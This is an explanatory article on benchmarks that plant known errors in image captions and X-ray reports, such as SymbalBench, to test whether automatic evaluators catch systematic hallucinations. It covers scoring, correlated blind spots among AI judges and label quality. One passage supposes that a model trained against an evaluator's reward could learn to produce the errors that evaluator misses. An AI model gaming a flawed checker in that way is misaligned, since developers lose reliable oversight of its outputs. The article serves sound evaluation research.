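# Benchmarks with planted errors: testing whether evaluators catch systematic hallucination in image-text data

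## What is being tested: evaluators, hallucinations and recurring errors

A benchmark with planted errors is a test for automatic checkers of AI output. Its designers take correct outputs, such as accurate descriptions of photographs, insert known mistakes, and count how many a checker finds. Most of this work concerns multimodal models, AI models that take images and text as input or produce images from text. Many of them can describe a photograph in fluent paragraphs, but these often contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. A captioner is a multimodal model whose image descriptions are being checked.

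A captioner might describe a photograph of a city bus at a stop in several accurate sentences but also mention a handbag on the ground near a passenger when there is none. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small captioner with freely available weights, makes this mistake. In *Symbal*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) ran it on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and found that its captions were 3.1 times as likely to contain a false handbag when the image showed a bus as when it did not.

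In an invented example, a captioner writes 1,000 captions, 200 of them for photographs with a bus. It mentions a handbag that isn't in the photograph in 60 of the 200 bus captions (30%) and in 80 of the other 800 (10%). Someone who reads one of those 60 captions finds a single error, much like a wrong colour or a miscounted dog. The connection with buses appears only when someone compares the two rates.

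Varma and colleagues treat a caption as a collection of facts (in practice, its sentences) and an image as a collection of visual features. A caption is wrong if at least one of its facts matches nothing in the image. The error is systematic, or what they call a systematic misalignment, if the same false fact *t* tends to recur in captions of images that show the same visual feature *v*. In the example, *t* is the handbag and *v* is the bus. This tendency can be weak. Most of the invented bus captions have no false handbag, and more than half of the false handbags have no bus beside them.

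Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, use a slightly different definition. They count a hallucination as systematic when a cluster of similar images leads a model to see the same absent object. They searched a web-scale image collection for 380 kinds of object and found more than 19,000 such clusters for three models. Some are easy to understand, such as the sheet music that made a model report a cello, but others are unexpected, such as the pictures of beads that made one report a leopard.

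All of these are natural errors, meaning that a model made them and someone found and labelled them afterwards. A planted error is one that a benchmark designer inserted, so the designer already knows where it is. Natural errors remain common. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked captions sentence by sentence and found something false in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 26.6% of those from ShareGPT, an older captioner. Captions run to several sentences, and even at the lower rate, more than a quarter of five-sentence captions would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently. A third label, "unknown", covered objects too small to make out and claims about smell or wind, which no photograph can settle.

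### Two kinds of evaluator

An item-level evaluator, also called a judge or detector, is a model or metric that judges one output at a time. It is often a multimodal model. Saito and colleagues give theirs an image and one sentence and prompt it to score how well the two match on a scale from 0 to 100. Older metrics such as CLIPScore convert the image and the text into vectors and measure how closely the vectors align.

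A dataset-level evaluator reads a whole set of image-caption pairs and has to name the recurring error. The right answer for the thousand captions would be "handbag, when there is a bus".

An evaluator that succeeds at the first task may still fail at the second. A perfect item-level evaluator would flag all 140 false handbags, but someone would still have to collect the flags, notice that handbags recur, and work out that the images have buses in common. A dataset-level evaluator can work even with mediocre item-level judgments. Varma and colleagues' method, Symbal, averages such judgments over groups of similar sentences, so scattered misjudgments should largely cancel out, but a misjudgment that affects a whole group will not.

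Developers use item-level evaluators mainly because human checkers are slow and expensive. They use the evaluators' grades to rank competing models. They also use evaluators to filter training data, since captioning models now write many of the captions from which new multimodal models learn, and a detector can remove the bad image-caption pairs. In some training methods the evaluator's verdict becomes the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seeing Isn't Believing* that if an evaluator misses a type of error, using it as a reward could encourage that error. Their benchmark, FOCUS, plants single errors in answers, captions and images.

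A systematic error probably does the most harm when an evaluator is used to filter training data. Varma and colleagues expect a model trained on captions that repeat a false fact to learn the link between *t* and *v*. A filter that removes the captions with miscounted dogs but keeps those with the handbag error would pass that link on to the next captioner.

### How to score an evaluator

Take another invented batch of 1,000 captions, of which 100 contain a false statement. An item-level evaluator goes through all of them.

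| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption with a false statement | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct caption | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong captions that the evaluator flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct captions that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since an evaluator that flags everything detects every error. To measure false alarms, designers use correct outputs or harmless edits, which are changes, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the score. When errors are rare, even a 10% false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. In this example, 90 of the 160 flagged captions are correct.

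Most evaluators give a score instead of a yes or no, so both rates depend on where the user sets the cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that the evaluator rates a random correct item above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The evaluator in the table has only two grades, pass and flag. It passes the correct caption and flags the wrong one in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs, and gives both captions the same grade in another 34%. Its AUROC is therefore 63% + 17% = 80%.

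How high an evaluator's AUROC needs to be depends on how it is used. Saito and colleagues filtered GPT-4o's captions with Llama-4, an open-weight model from Meta whose AUROC on those captions was only 67.8%. They kept the top-scoring fifth of the sentences, and 5.0% of those were wrong. Llama-4 may therefore be good enough for someone who can discard most of their captions, but it would be little use to someone who had to decide about every caption.

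A dataset-level evaluator gives one answer per dataset, so its score is the share of datasets for which its answer includes both *t* and *v*.

Either kind of evaluator can work with or without a reference, which is a trusted correct description of the image. A reference-based evaluator receives the image and the output along with a reference to compare the output with, while a reference-free evaluator receives only the image and the output. Most images have no reference, and existing references can be incomplete. The human captions in COCO, for example, are typically a single sentence or phrase about whatever is most noticeable, so an image whose caption mentions a bus and no handbag may still show a handbag.

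None of these rates shows which errors an evaluator misses. The detection rate in the table would be 70% whether the 30 missed captions contained unrelated errors or all mentioned a nonexistent handbag beside a bus.

### Why recurring errors are harder to catch

Varma and colleagues illustrate the danger with chest X-rays. A pacemaker, an implanted device that regulates the heartbeat, is easy to see on the image. Many patients who have one also have an enlarged heart, but not all do. A model that writes radiology reports can learn this association in training and then report an enlarged heart because it detects a pacemaker, whatever the size of the heart. The resulting report reads like many true ones, so the error is much harder to catch than a caption that mentions an object implausible in the scene.

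Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, propose that object hallucinations generally stem mainly from models linking objects that often appear together in their training data. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measure this effect. They scored pairs of objects by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two things appear together than chance would predict. For each image, they then picked one absent object that strongly matched the scene and another at random. For a baseball photograph with a bat but no cap, these were "baseball cap" and "statue". When asked whether the object was present, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered no 91.1% of the time for random objects but only 54.6% for matching ones. Qwen2-VL-7B, the most robust of the five models on this test, fell from 97.9% to 86.8%.

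Some of that gap may come from bad labels, because an object that fits the scene is also more likely to be present but missed by annotators. Augustin and colleagues rechecked 137 apparent false positives from one model on POPE, an older benchmark built on COCO's labels, and found that the object was present in 25.5% of them. Khayatan and colleagues used two further models to verify that objects were absent, which should help, but those models could have the same associations between objects and scenes.

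The wording of a question matters even more. Khayatan and colleagues also asked questions that assumed the absent object was there, such as what logo was on the cap. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false premise in 6.3% of cases and the best model in 64.8%. An evaluator is in a somewhat similar position because the caption in its prompt already describes the handbag as present, although the evaluator is also told to look for mistakes.

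Saito and colleagues found that an evaluator, Llama-4, was itself biased towards plausible falsehoods. They measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to each caption sentence when it was paired with a random image, so that almost only the language could affect the result. The false sentences received higher probabilities than the true ones. However, plausibility cannot be the only basis for Llama-4's judgments, because it still separated true sentences from false ones quite well for the weaker captioners.

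An evaluator could resist this pull by looking at the image, but multimodal models often make little use of it. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, they barely changed on 40% to 97% of the samples. The models' vision components did register the blur. On samples where the answer hardly ever changed, a simple classifier could detect the blur from those components 72% to 79% of the time. Detecting a blur doesn't require knowing what was in the blurred area, so this does not prove that the models had the right answer available. Different models also tended to ignore the image on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang suspects shared pretraining methods are the reason, but the study did not test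 this because it compared finished models without varying their training.

Systematic errors are worrying mainly because the evaluator may share the weaknesses that cause them. If it learned from similar data, it may also expect a handbag beside a bus. In *DASH*, Augustin and colleagues took the images that had fooled one model and showed them to others. The share that also fooled them ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for the most susceptible model.

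*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 multimodal models on questions about images. Whether one model answered correctly correlated with whether another did, at an average of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. By one measure, the 17 models carried the information of fewer than three independent voters. Part of this correlation must arise because some questions are hard for all the models.

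In text-only judging, item difficulty does not fully explain why models make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for item difficulty, as measured by weaker judges, left the average correlation between the frontier judges' errors almost unchanged. The paper treats *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three judges ρ was 0.56, so the panel was worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding similar models to a panel therefore protects against errors less than the number of judges suggests.

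*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge in question answering marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. The closest evidence for captions comes from Saito and colleagues, who tested detectors on captions from eight captioners. Llama-4 had an average AUROC of 70.6% across all eight, but only 59.9% on its own captions. GPT-5-mini scored 73.0% on those same captions, close to its average of 73.4%, so they were not unusually hard to check.

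## Why designers plant errors instead of collecting them

Suppose a dataset-level evaluator processes 4,000 captions from a new captioner and reports that the captions mention nonexistent handbags when the image contains a bus. Someone could check this by counting the false handbags in the captions for bus photographs. But the evaluator may have missed a stronger pattern, and nobody has a list of the true patterns to compare its answer with. An answer of "no pattern" would be even harder to check. Varma and colleagues say they plant errors because, without known answers, they would struggle to tell whether a reported pattern was right or to compare methods. They consider labelling by hand intractable for datasets with thousands of images and detailed captions.

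Single errors are easier, since a person can compare one sentence with one photograph. The obstacle there is mostly cost.

### The cost of collecting natural errors

Collecting errors takes more checking as captioners improve, because errors become rarer. In HalDec-Bench, human checkers found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences. At that rate, a designer who wanted 1,000 false sentences would have to check about 1,000 / 0.065 ≈ 15,400. At ShareGPT's 26.6%, about 3,800 would be enough.

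A designer has good reason to want 1,000 errors rather than 100. If an evaluator catches 70 of 100 errors, the 95% margin of error on its detection rate is about nine percentage points. With 1,000 errors and the same detection rate, the margin falls to about three points. Finding rare types of error takes far more checking. If one false sentence in 100 misstates where someone is looking, collecting 100 of those mistakes would take about 10,000 false sentences, which means checking over 150,000 sentences in all.

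Collecting natural examples of an error pattern also takes a lot of work. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of images show a bus and 5% of the captions for those images mention a handbag that isn't there. Then 0.2% of all captions contain the error, so finding 100 examples requires checking about 50,000 captions. At a minute each, that takes more than 800 hours for a single pattern. SymbalBench, built by Varma and colleagues, has 420 datasets, each with its own labelled answer.

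A designer who already suspected the bus captions could check only those 2,000 and a similar number of others for comparison. This would save more than 90% of the work, but the benchmark would contain only patterns that people had already guessed, and a dataset-level evaluator is most useful for finding patterns that nobody has guessed.

A panel of AI models could label the natural errors more cheaply. But the panel would mislabel any kind of error that its members all miss, and an evaluator that misses the same errors would be marked correct. *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of judges that check factual claims in text, avoids this problem by corrupting the claims on purpose. Its designers know which claims are false, so they can look for those that several judges miss together.

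### What planting offers

Planted errors come labelled, and rare ones are no harder to produce than common ones. Designers can also rerun an automated procedure on new images. Varma and colleagues point out that their procedure can produce hundreds of test datasets and extends to specialised fields such as medical imaging.

Planting also lets a designer vary one thing at a time. If an evaluator misses more errors in GPT-5's natural captions than in ShareGPT's, GPT-5's errors may be subtler, or its captions may differ in length or style, and it is hard to separate these explanations. With planted errors, the designer can make two versions of the same caption set, adding the same false handbag to 10% of the bus captions in one and 60% in the other, and see how much the frequency matters.

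Designers of text benchmarks argue similarly. HaluCheck contains about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered items in English and Chinese. Some are factual passages, and others are records of AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools over several steps. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) justify planting errors by arguing that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to label. Because they know exactly which words they changed, they can ask an evaluator to locate and correct the mistake. They can also generate new items, which reduces the risk that a model was trained on the test.

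Qiu and colleagues tried to base their planted errors on real ones. They first measured which parts of a text language models most often get wrong, and found high error rates for numbers and dates. They then designed three kinds of edit: altered numbers, facts transferred from one person or place to another, and invented details. They made each edit obvious, moderate or subtle to examine how detection changes with difficulty. On the altered factual passages, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached about 84% accuracy. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, where answering "uncertain" every time would score 50%.

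Planted labels are accurate only if the edit worked as intended, although Varma and colleagues describe them as guaranteed to be accurate. In *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o inserted 11 types of error into correct texts and then filtered the results against a list of criteria, which 82.3% passed. For the test set, two people checked each of 1,240 planted items, and only 66.37% met the requirements. Some of the rejected items probably contained an error of the wrong type, since the checkers also required each error to match its intended category. They repaired many of the rejects, which left 1,124 usable items. Planting therefore still takes human work, though much less than checking 15,400 sentences.

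### Agreement with human raters

Designers often test an evaluator by having it rate a set of outputs that people have also rated, then measuring how closely the ratings agree. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) used this method in JUDGE-BENCH, which combines 20 datasets with human judgments of over 70,000 items. The 11 language models they tested agreed well with people on some tasks, such as judging whether a text follows instructions, but agreement varied between tasks and even within them. One clear advantage of this method over planting errors is that model outputs contain natural errors, including kinds that no designer would think to plant.

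Its main weakness is that it produces an average. Suppose the invented captioner from earlier makes only 140 errors in 1,000 captions: 60 false handbags beside buses and 80 elsewhere. An evaluator that catches the 80 but misses all 60 beside buses would agree with careful human checkers on 940 captions, or 94%. An evaluator that misses 60 of the 140 errors at random would have the same agreement rate.

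Most of that 94% comes from the fact that most captions are correct. An evaluator that passed every caption would agree with people 86% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges, warn that raw agreement ignores chance and overstates how well a judge can discriminate. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

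Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side flags a caption. People flag 14% of the captions and the evaluator flags 8%, so *p*ₑ = 0.14 × 0.08 + 0.86 × 0.92 ≈ 0.80 and κ ≈ 0.70. The evaluator that passes everything gets 0, as it should. But κ is 0.70 whether the 60 misses are random or all beside buses, so correcting for chance does not reveal the blind spot.

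An overall detection rate would hide it too. But a designer who planted the handbags knows which captions pair them with a bus and can calculate a separate rate for those captions. With human ratings, someone would first have to think of sorting the errors by what else was in the photograph.

Agreement with human raters is also hard to interpret when the raters disagree with one another. Guerdan, Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) note that rating criteria often allow several reasonable answers, but many studies make each rater pick one. They found that this can lead studies to rank judges incorrectly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an example from the Thai bar exam. On three contested marks, one examiner was consistently strict and two were generous, while three language models fell in between. Both views were consistent with the exam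 regulations, but the models' agreement score depended on which view the benchmark treated as correct.

The choice of rater can matter even when people agree fairly well. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three people rated the same 50 answers and considered 52%, 54% and 70% of them appropriate. A judge that approved 70% would seem about right compared with the most generous rater, but much too lenient compared with the strictest.

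Pooling the ratings tends to favour the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a language model can replace human annotators. In its simulation of a larger and a smaller group of raters, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. When human agreement was very low, even a model that answered at random could pass. Real LLM judges may also favour particular groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that, without instructions to the contrary, they tend to align with White, college-educated annotators.

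These disagreements probably matter less for captions than for essays or medical advice. Whether there is a handbag beside the bus is usually a question of fact, and people who disagree can check the image again.

### The precedent in software testing

Software engineers have long had a similar problem. A test suite is a set of automatic checks that compare what a program does with what it should do. A good suite catches most of the program's faults, but nobody knows how many faults a program has. In mutation testing, engineers therefore make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault, such as a "less than" sign in place of "greater than" or a missing statement. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the test suite detects. In a caption benchmark, the gold output corresponds to the original program and the evaluator to the test suite.

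Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) tested whether mutants are a fair substitute for real faults. They concluded that mutants resemble real faults, but that faults people insert by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. Their evidence on real faults came from a single program of about 6,000 lines. Namin and Kakarla repeated the work with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

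*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger study of five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. The researchers searched the programs' histories for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and found 1,179 candidates. They discarded those they couldn't compile, reproduce with a test, or separate from unrelated changes, which left 357 real faults. They also generated 230,000 mutants.

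For each real fault, they compared test suites that differed by a single test, the one that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute, adding that test should also raise the mutation score. It did for 73% of the faults. Some of this effect arises because a new test may run code the old suite never reached, and so catch more faults of every kind. The mutation score still rose in 59% of the 258 comparisons where the new test reached no additional code.

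For the other 95 faults, the test that exposed the real fault caught no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined these faults by hand and judged that better mutation rules could deal with 32. They saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63, nearly 18% of all the faults. Most of those came from a wrong algorithm, which a small change to correct code does not reproduce.

They also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that those with higher mutation scores were generally better at finding real faults. Among suites that reached the same amount of code, one that caught a given real fault had a higher mutation score than one that missed it in an average of 66% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the program. This is the same kind of measure as AUROC. Mutation scores are therefore informative about real faults, but far from a perfect guide to them. The sample also leaves out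 faults that developers never noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

Some later work is less favourable. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study by Patterson and colleagues, which concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults when comparing methods for choosing which tests to run first. It also suggests that mutants could be spread more evenly through a program than real faults. A caption benchmark that scatters single errors at random could differ from real captions in a similar way, because systematic errors cluster around a visual feature.

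In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) write that all experiments with artificial faults rest on the hypothesis that these faults have some realistic properties, so results obtained with them are realistic too. Benchmarks with planted hallucinations depend on a similar assumption, that an evaluator that catches planted errors will also catch natural ones.

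How much people must assume about planted errors depends on how they use the benchmark's scores. Someone choosing between two evaluators only needs to assume that the one that catches more planted errors also catches more natural ones. Just and colleagues found support for this assumption in software testing, and deliberately avoided interpreting the absolute size of a mutation score. Someone filtering training data needs a stronger assumption, because they want to know what share of natural errors, such as the false handbags, will get through. A 70% detection rate on planted errors means that about 30% will get through only if natural errors are about equally hard to catch.

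Planted errors also differ from software mutants in how they can be detected. A test suite detects a mutant only when the altered program behaves differently, whereas an evaluator reads the altered caption itself and may notice that one sentence sounds unlike the others. Such a trace of the planting procedure, called an artefact, would not appear in a natural error, and it can let the evaluator detect the planted one without looking at the image.

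## How a recurring error is planted across a dataset

To make each of SymbalBench's 420 datasets, Varma and colleagues start with images that already have accurate captions. They choose a false fact *t*, such as the presence of a handbag, and a visual feature *v*, such as a bus. They then add a sentence asserting *t* to some of the captions, more often when the image shows *v* than when it doesn't.

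Of the datasets, 360 contain everyday photographs and 60 contain chest X-rays. Together they have 1.7 million image-text pairs but only 6,582 different images, because the photograph datasets all reuse the same 4,349 photographs and the X-ray datasets all reuse the same 2,233 X-rays. Datasets of the same image type differ only in their planted sentences. The 360 photograph results are therefore less independent than they look, since one badly labelled photograph can affect many datasets.

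### Clean captions and clean references

The photographs come from COCO's 2017 validation split, which has 5,000 images. Each has five short human captions and labels for objects from 80 categories. Varma and colleagues discard the label of any object that covers less than 5% of the image, so that *v* is always easy to see, and drop the 651 photographs that have no labels left. For each of the remaining 4,349, they pick two of the five captions at random and join them. An invented example is "A white bus stopped at a kerb. Several people wait next to a city bus." If they choose this caption for the planted error, they add a third sentence about a handbag.

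The designers use the other three human captions as the reference and add nothing to them, so the reference stays free of the planted error. An evaluator receives the reference only in the reference-based version of the benchmark.

The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. A report usually has a Findings section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and an Impressions section, which gives the conclusions. Varma and colleagues use the Impressions section as the caption, leaving out any sentence in which a program finds no disease or anatomy described as present. The reference is both sections of the original report.

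This choice of reference makes the planted sentence easy to find. Every true sentence in the caption comes from the Impressions section, so it should also appear word for word in the reference, while the planted sentence usually won't. An evaluator could find the false disease by comparing the two texts, without looking at the X-ray or knowing any medicine. This would not work on a captioner's reports, because a captioner writes its own sentences, or on the photographs, because their references and captions are separate human descriptions.

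### The choice of pairs

For photographs, both *t* and *v* come from COCO's 80 categories. Varma and colleagues classify these pairs as random, popular or adversarial. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the same names for three ways of choosing absent objects for POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is in a photograph. A random object can be any absent category, a popular object is one that is among the most common in the whole collection, and an adversarial object is one that often appears alongside the objects in the photograph.

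The popular and adversarial choices imitate mistakes that models make. Li and colleagues examined captions from four models and found that 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects belonged to COCO's ten most common categories. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with one.

SymbalBench probably adapts these rules to choose one false object for each visual feature. It pairs keyboards with a false zebra, truck or mouse, and ovens with a false giraffe, cup or sink. Each set seems to contain one random, one popular and one adversarial choice. Because people appear in so many photographs, "person" is the false fact in roughly a quarter of the photograph pairs. An evaluator that always included "person" among its guesses would therefore get half of the answer right for those pairs.

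For X-rays, the false fact is one of five conditions:

- an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly)
- air around a lung (pneumothorax)
- a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis)
- fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion)
- fluid in the lungs (edema)

The visual feature is a pacemaker, a chest tube, a breathing tube, surgical clips, or the wires that hold the breastbone together after heart surgery. The benchmark includes all 25 combinations, among them the pacemaker and enlarged heart from the introduction. Varma and colleagues chose such pairs because earlier studies had found that medical imaging models learn false links between devices and diseases.

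### The planted sentences

Varma and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 50 templates for the false sentences used with photographs. For each caption, they picked a template at random and filled in the object. A template might be "A ___ is visible in the scene", which would give "A handbag is visible in the scene."

If 10% of the 4,349 captions receive a false handbag, each of the 50 templates produces the same handbag sentence about nine times. People describing different photographs write identical sentences much less often, so a program that counted repeated sentences could probably find the handbag without looking at the images. It might also find the bus, because the human-written sentences in the same captions will often mention one. An evaluator could in principle identify both the bus and the handbag from the text alone, so a high score on the photograph datasets does not prove that it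 used the images.

The planted X-ray sentences are more natural. For each disease, Varma and colleagues take the 50 sentences that most often report it in MIMIC-CXR's training split and add one at random. The planted sentence matches the style of the sentences around it, and the same wording is likely to appear in unaltered reports too. Style therefore gives little sign that a sentence was planted, but comparing the report with the reference still reveals it.

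### Association strength

The designers also decide how closely *t* should go with *v*. They measure this with Cramér's V, a number from 0 (no association) to 1 (*t* appears exactly when *v* does). To calculate it, they need to count four kinds of image-caption pair:

| | Caption has the false *t* | Caption does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shows *v* | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* |
| Image does not show *v* | *c* | *d* | *c* + *d* |
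| Total | *a* + *c* | *b* + *d* | *n* |

For a table of this size, the formula is:

V = |*ad* − *bc*| / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show a bus, and the designers add a false handbag to 100 captions. If 37 of those captions belong to bus photographs, then *a* = 37, *b* = 63, *c* = 63 and *d* = 837. The top of the fraction is 37 × 837 − 63 × 63 = 27,000 and the bottom is √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 90,000, so V is 0.3.

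When the two totals are equal, as they are here, V is how far the number of handbags on bus photographs has moved from the number expected by chance towards the maximum possible. If the designers scattered the 100 handbags at random, about 10 would land on bus photographs, and at most 100 could. The actual number is 37, which is 30% of the way from 10 to 100, so V is about 0.3.

Varma and colleagues use strengths of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the photographs. In the example, these would look as follows:

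| V | False handbags with a bus | False handbags without a bus | Share of bus captions with the error | Share of other captions with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 37% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 64% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 | 91% | 1% |

At 0.3, an evaluator that collected all the photographs captioned with a false handbag and looked for what they had in common would find that nearly two-thirds of them show no bus. At 0.9, almost all of them show a bus, and almost every bus caption has the error.

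The designers could also produce a weak association, with V again at 0.3, by adding only ten handbags, all on bus photographs, even though every false handbag would then have a bus beside it. The number of handbags can vary much less when V is 0.9, because *t* and *v* must then be about equally common. With 100 bus photographs, the designers would have to add between 83 and 120 handbags.

V also differs from the ratio of the two error rates, so a rare error can depend heavily on a visual feature and still have a low V. The invented captioner from the introduction mentions a false handbag in 30% of its 200 bus captions and 10% of its 800 others, which gives V ≈ 0.23. If the rates were 3% and 1%, the error would still be three times as likely in a bus caption, but V would be only about 0.07.

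Even the weakest level in SymbalBench is a strong statistical pattern. In a two-by-two table, V² multiplied by the number of images is the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. For V = 0.3 and 1,000 images it is 90, while anything above 3.8 is significant at the usual 5% level. Even after correcting for tests of all 6,320 ordered pairs of COCO categories, the threshold is only about 20. The pattern would be easy to find with perfect lists of which captions had which false object and which photographs showed what. Evaluators don't have those lists, so they have to work out which statements are false, and then which of the many things in the photographs matters.

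Some pairs probably can't reach all three strengths, because Varma and colleagues add *t* only where it isn't already present, and many objects rarely appear without the object they're paired with. If 90 of 100 surfboard photographs also show a person, only ten can receive a false "person". Even if all ten did and no other photograph did, V would be only 0.3. This may explain why SymbalBench has only 360 photograph datasets from more than 120 pairs, and 60 X-ray datasets from 25 pairs. If every pair appeared at three strengths, there would be more than 360 photograph datasets and 75 X-ray datasets.

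### Are the planted objects really absent?

Before planting a sentence about an object, Varma and colleagues check that the photograph doesn't already show that object. They don't specify whether this check uses COCO's full list of objects or their shortened list, which omits objects covering less than 5% of the image.

The difference could be large. COCO photographs are typically about 640 by 480 pixels, so 5% is the area of a square with sides of roughly 124 pixels. A handbag on a pedestrian's shoulder usually covers much less. A person 60 pixels wide would have to be about 256 pixels tall to reach 5%, which is more than half the height of the photograph. If the check uses the shortened list, a street with a dozen distant pedestrians could count as having no people in it, and the "false" sentence about a person would be true. The designers also check that the captions don't mention *t*,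 which offers some protection, but two short captions omit much of what a photograph shows.

The planted sentence would also be true most often in the photographs the error is meant to accompany, since small handbags are probably more common near buses than near giraffes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that most of the planted objects are absent from the images. Symbal, which uses a multimodal model to check whether sentences match their images, identifies the right false object in over 90% of the photograph datasets. That would be surprising if most of the sentences about people were true, but it could still happen if a fair number of them were.

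Even the full list omits some objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel the same 5,000 photographs, and the number of objects rose from 36,781 to 51,487, partly because members of groups were labelled individually. In a separate check of 600 of the photographs, experts found that the original labels missed 13.1% of visible objects. Most of the missing objects were small. When the researchers counted only missing objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and that people had identified with high confidence, the number of missing labels fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

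These figures overstate the problem for SymbalBench because they count individual objects. If annotators label nine people and miss a tenth, the photograph is still labeled as containing people. The relevant figure is how often a photograph has no label for a category that it shows.

For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people rechecked the 500 COCO photographs in POPE and agreed on whether each supposedly absent object was there. They marked unclear cases, such as whether an airport vehicle counts as a car, as ambiguous.

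| How POPE chose the absent object | Actually present | Ambiguous | Confirmed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% | 90.5% |

If SymbalBench uses the full list, its error rates should be similar to POPE's, since it chooses objects in much the same way. They may be a little lower, because POPE uses only photographs with at least three labelled objects, which makes its scenes busier. The objects that annotators missed included people in the background and behind glass, which would affect the pair in which *t* is a person and *v* is a bus.

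Augustin and colleagues found a much higher rate, 25.5%, when they rechecked apparent false positives on POPE, but they looked only at cases where a model had reported the object. Even when few labels in a dataset are wrong, they can make up a large share of the cases where a model disagrees with the label. Wrong labels could likewise make up a large share of the planted errors that a good evaluator appears to miss.

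A few wrong labels hardly matter when testing a dataset-level evaluator. In the dataset with V = 0.6, 64 of the 100 bus captions mention a handbag that is supposedly not in the image. If six of those handbags are really there, V for the genuine errors is still about 0.56, and "handbag, when there is a bus" is still the right answer. Varma and colleagues' guarantee of accurate labels is therefore close to true for the answer to a whole dataset, at least with the full list. It does not hold for every caption, so anyone using these captions to test item-level evaluators should check them first.

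Small objects can also make *v* imprecise. If another 50 photographs show a bus that covers less than 5% of the image, and the designers count them as having no bus, their captions will receive the false handbag at the low background rate. An intended V of 0.6 would then fall to about 0.48 when measured across all photographs with a visible bus. The answer would again be the same, but the error would be harder to find than its label suggests.

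### What a radiologist's silence means

COCO's annotators tried to label every object from the 80 categories, but radiologists write reports for other doctors and don't list every disease that a patient lacks. To decide whether *t* and *v* are already present, Varma and colleagues combine physicians' annotations with the output of two programs, the CheXpert labeler and RadGraph-XL, which read only the text of the report. Where the programs' output determines the answer, a disease that the radiologist didn't mention probably counts as absent.

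It is often reasonable to assume that a finding a report doesn't mention is absent. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, notes that "unmentioned" and "negative" labels for MIMIC-CXR overlap heavily because radiologists often leave negative findings unstated. But radiologists may also leave out a disease that is visible but unimportant at the time. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) instructs people comparing pairs of reports that two reports can be equivalent even if one lists every finding and the other mentions only the key abnormalities.

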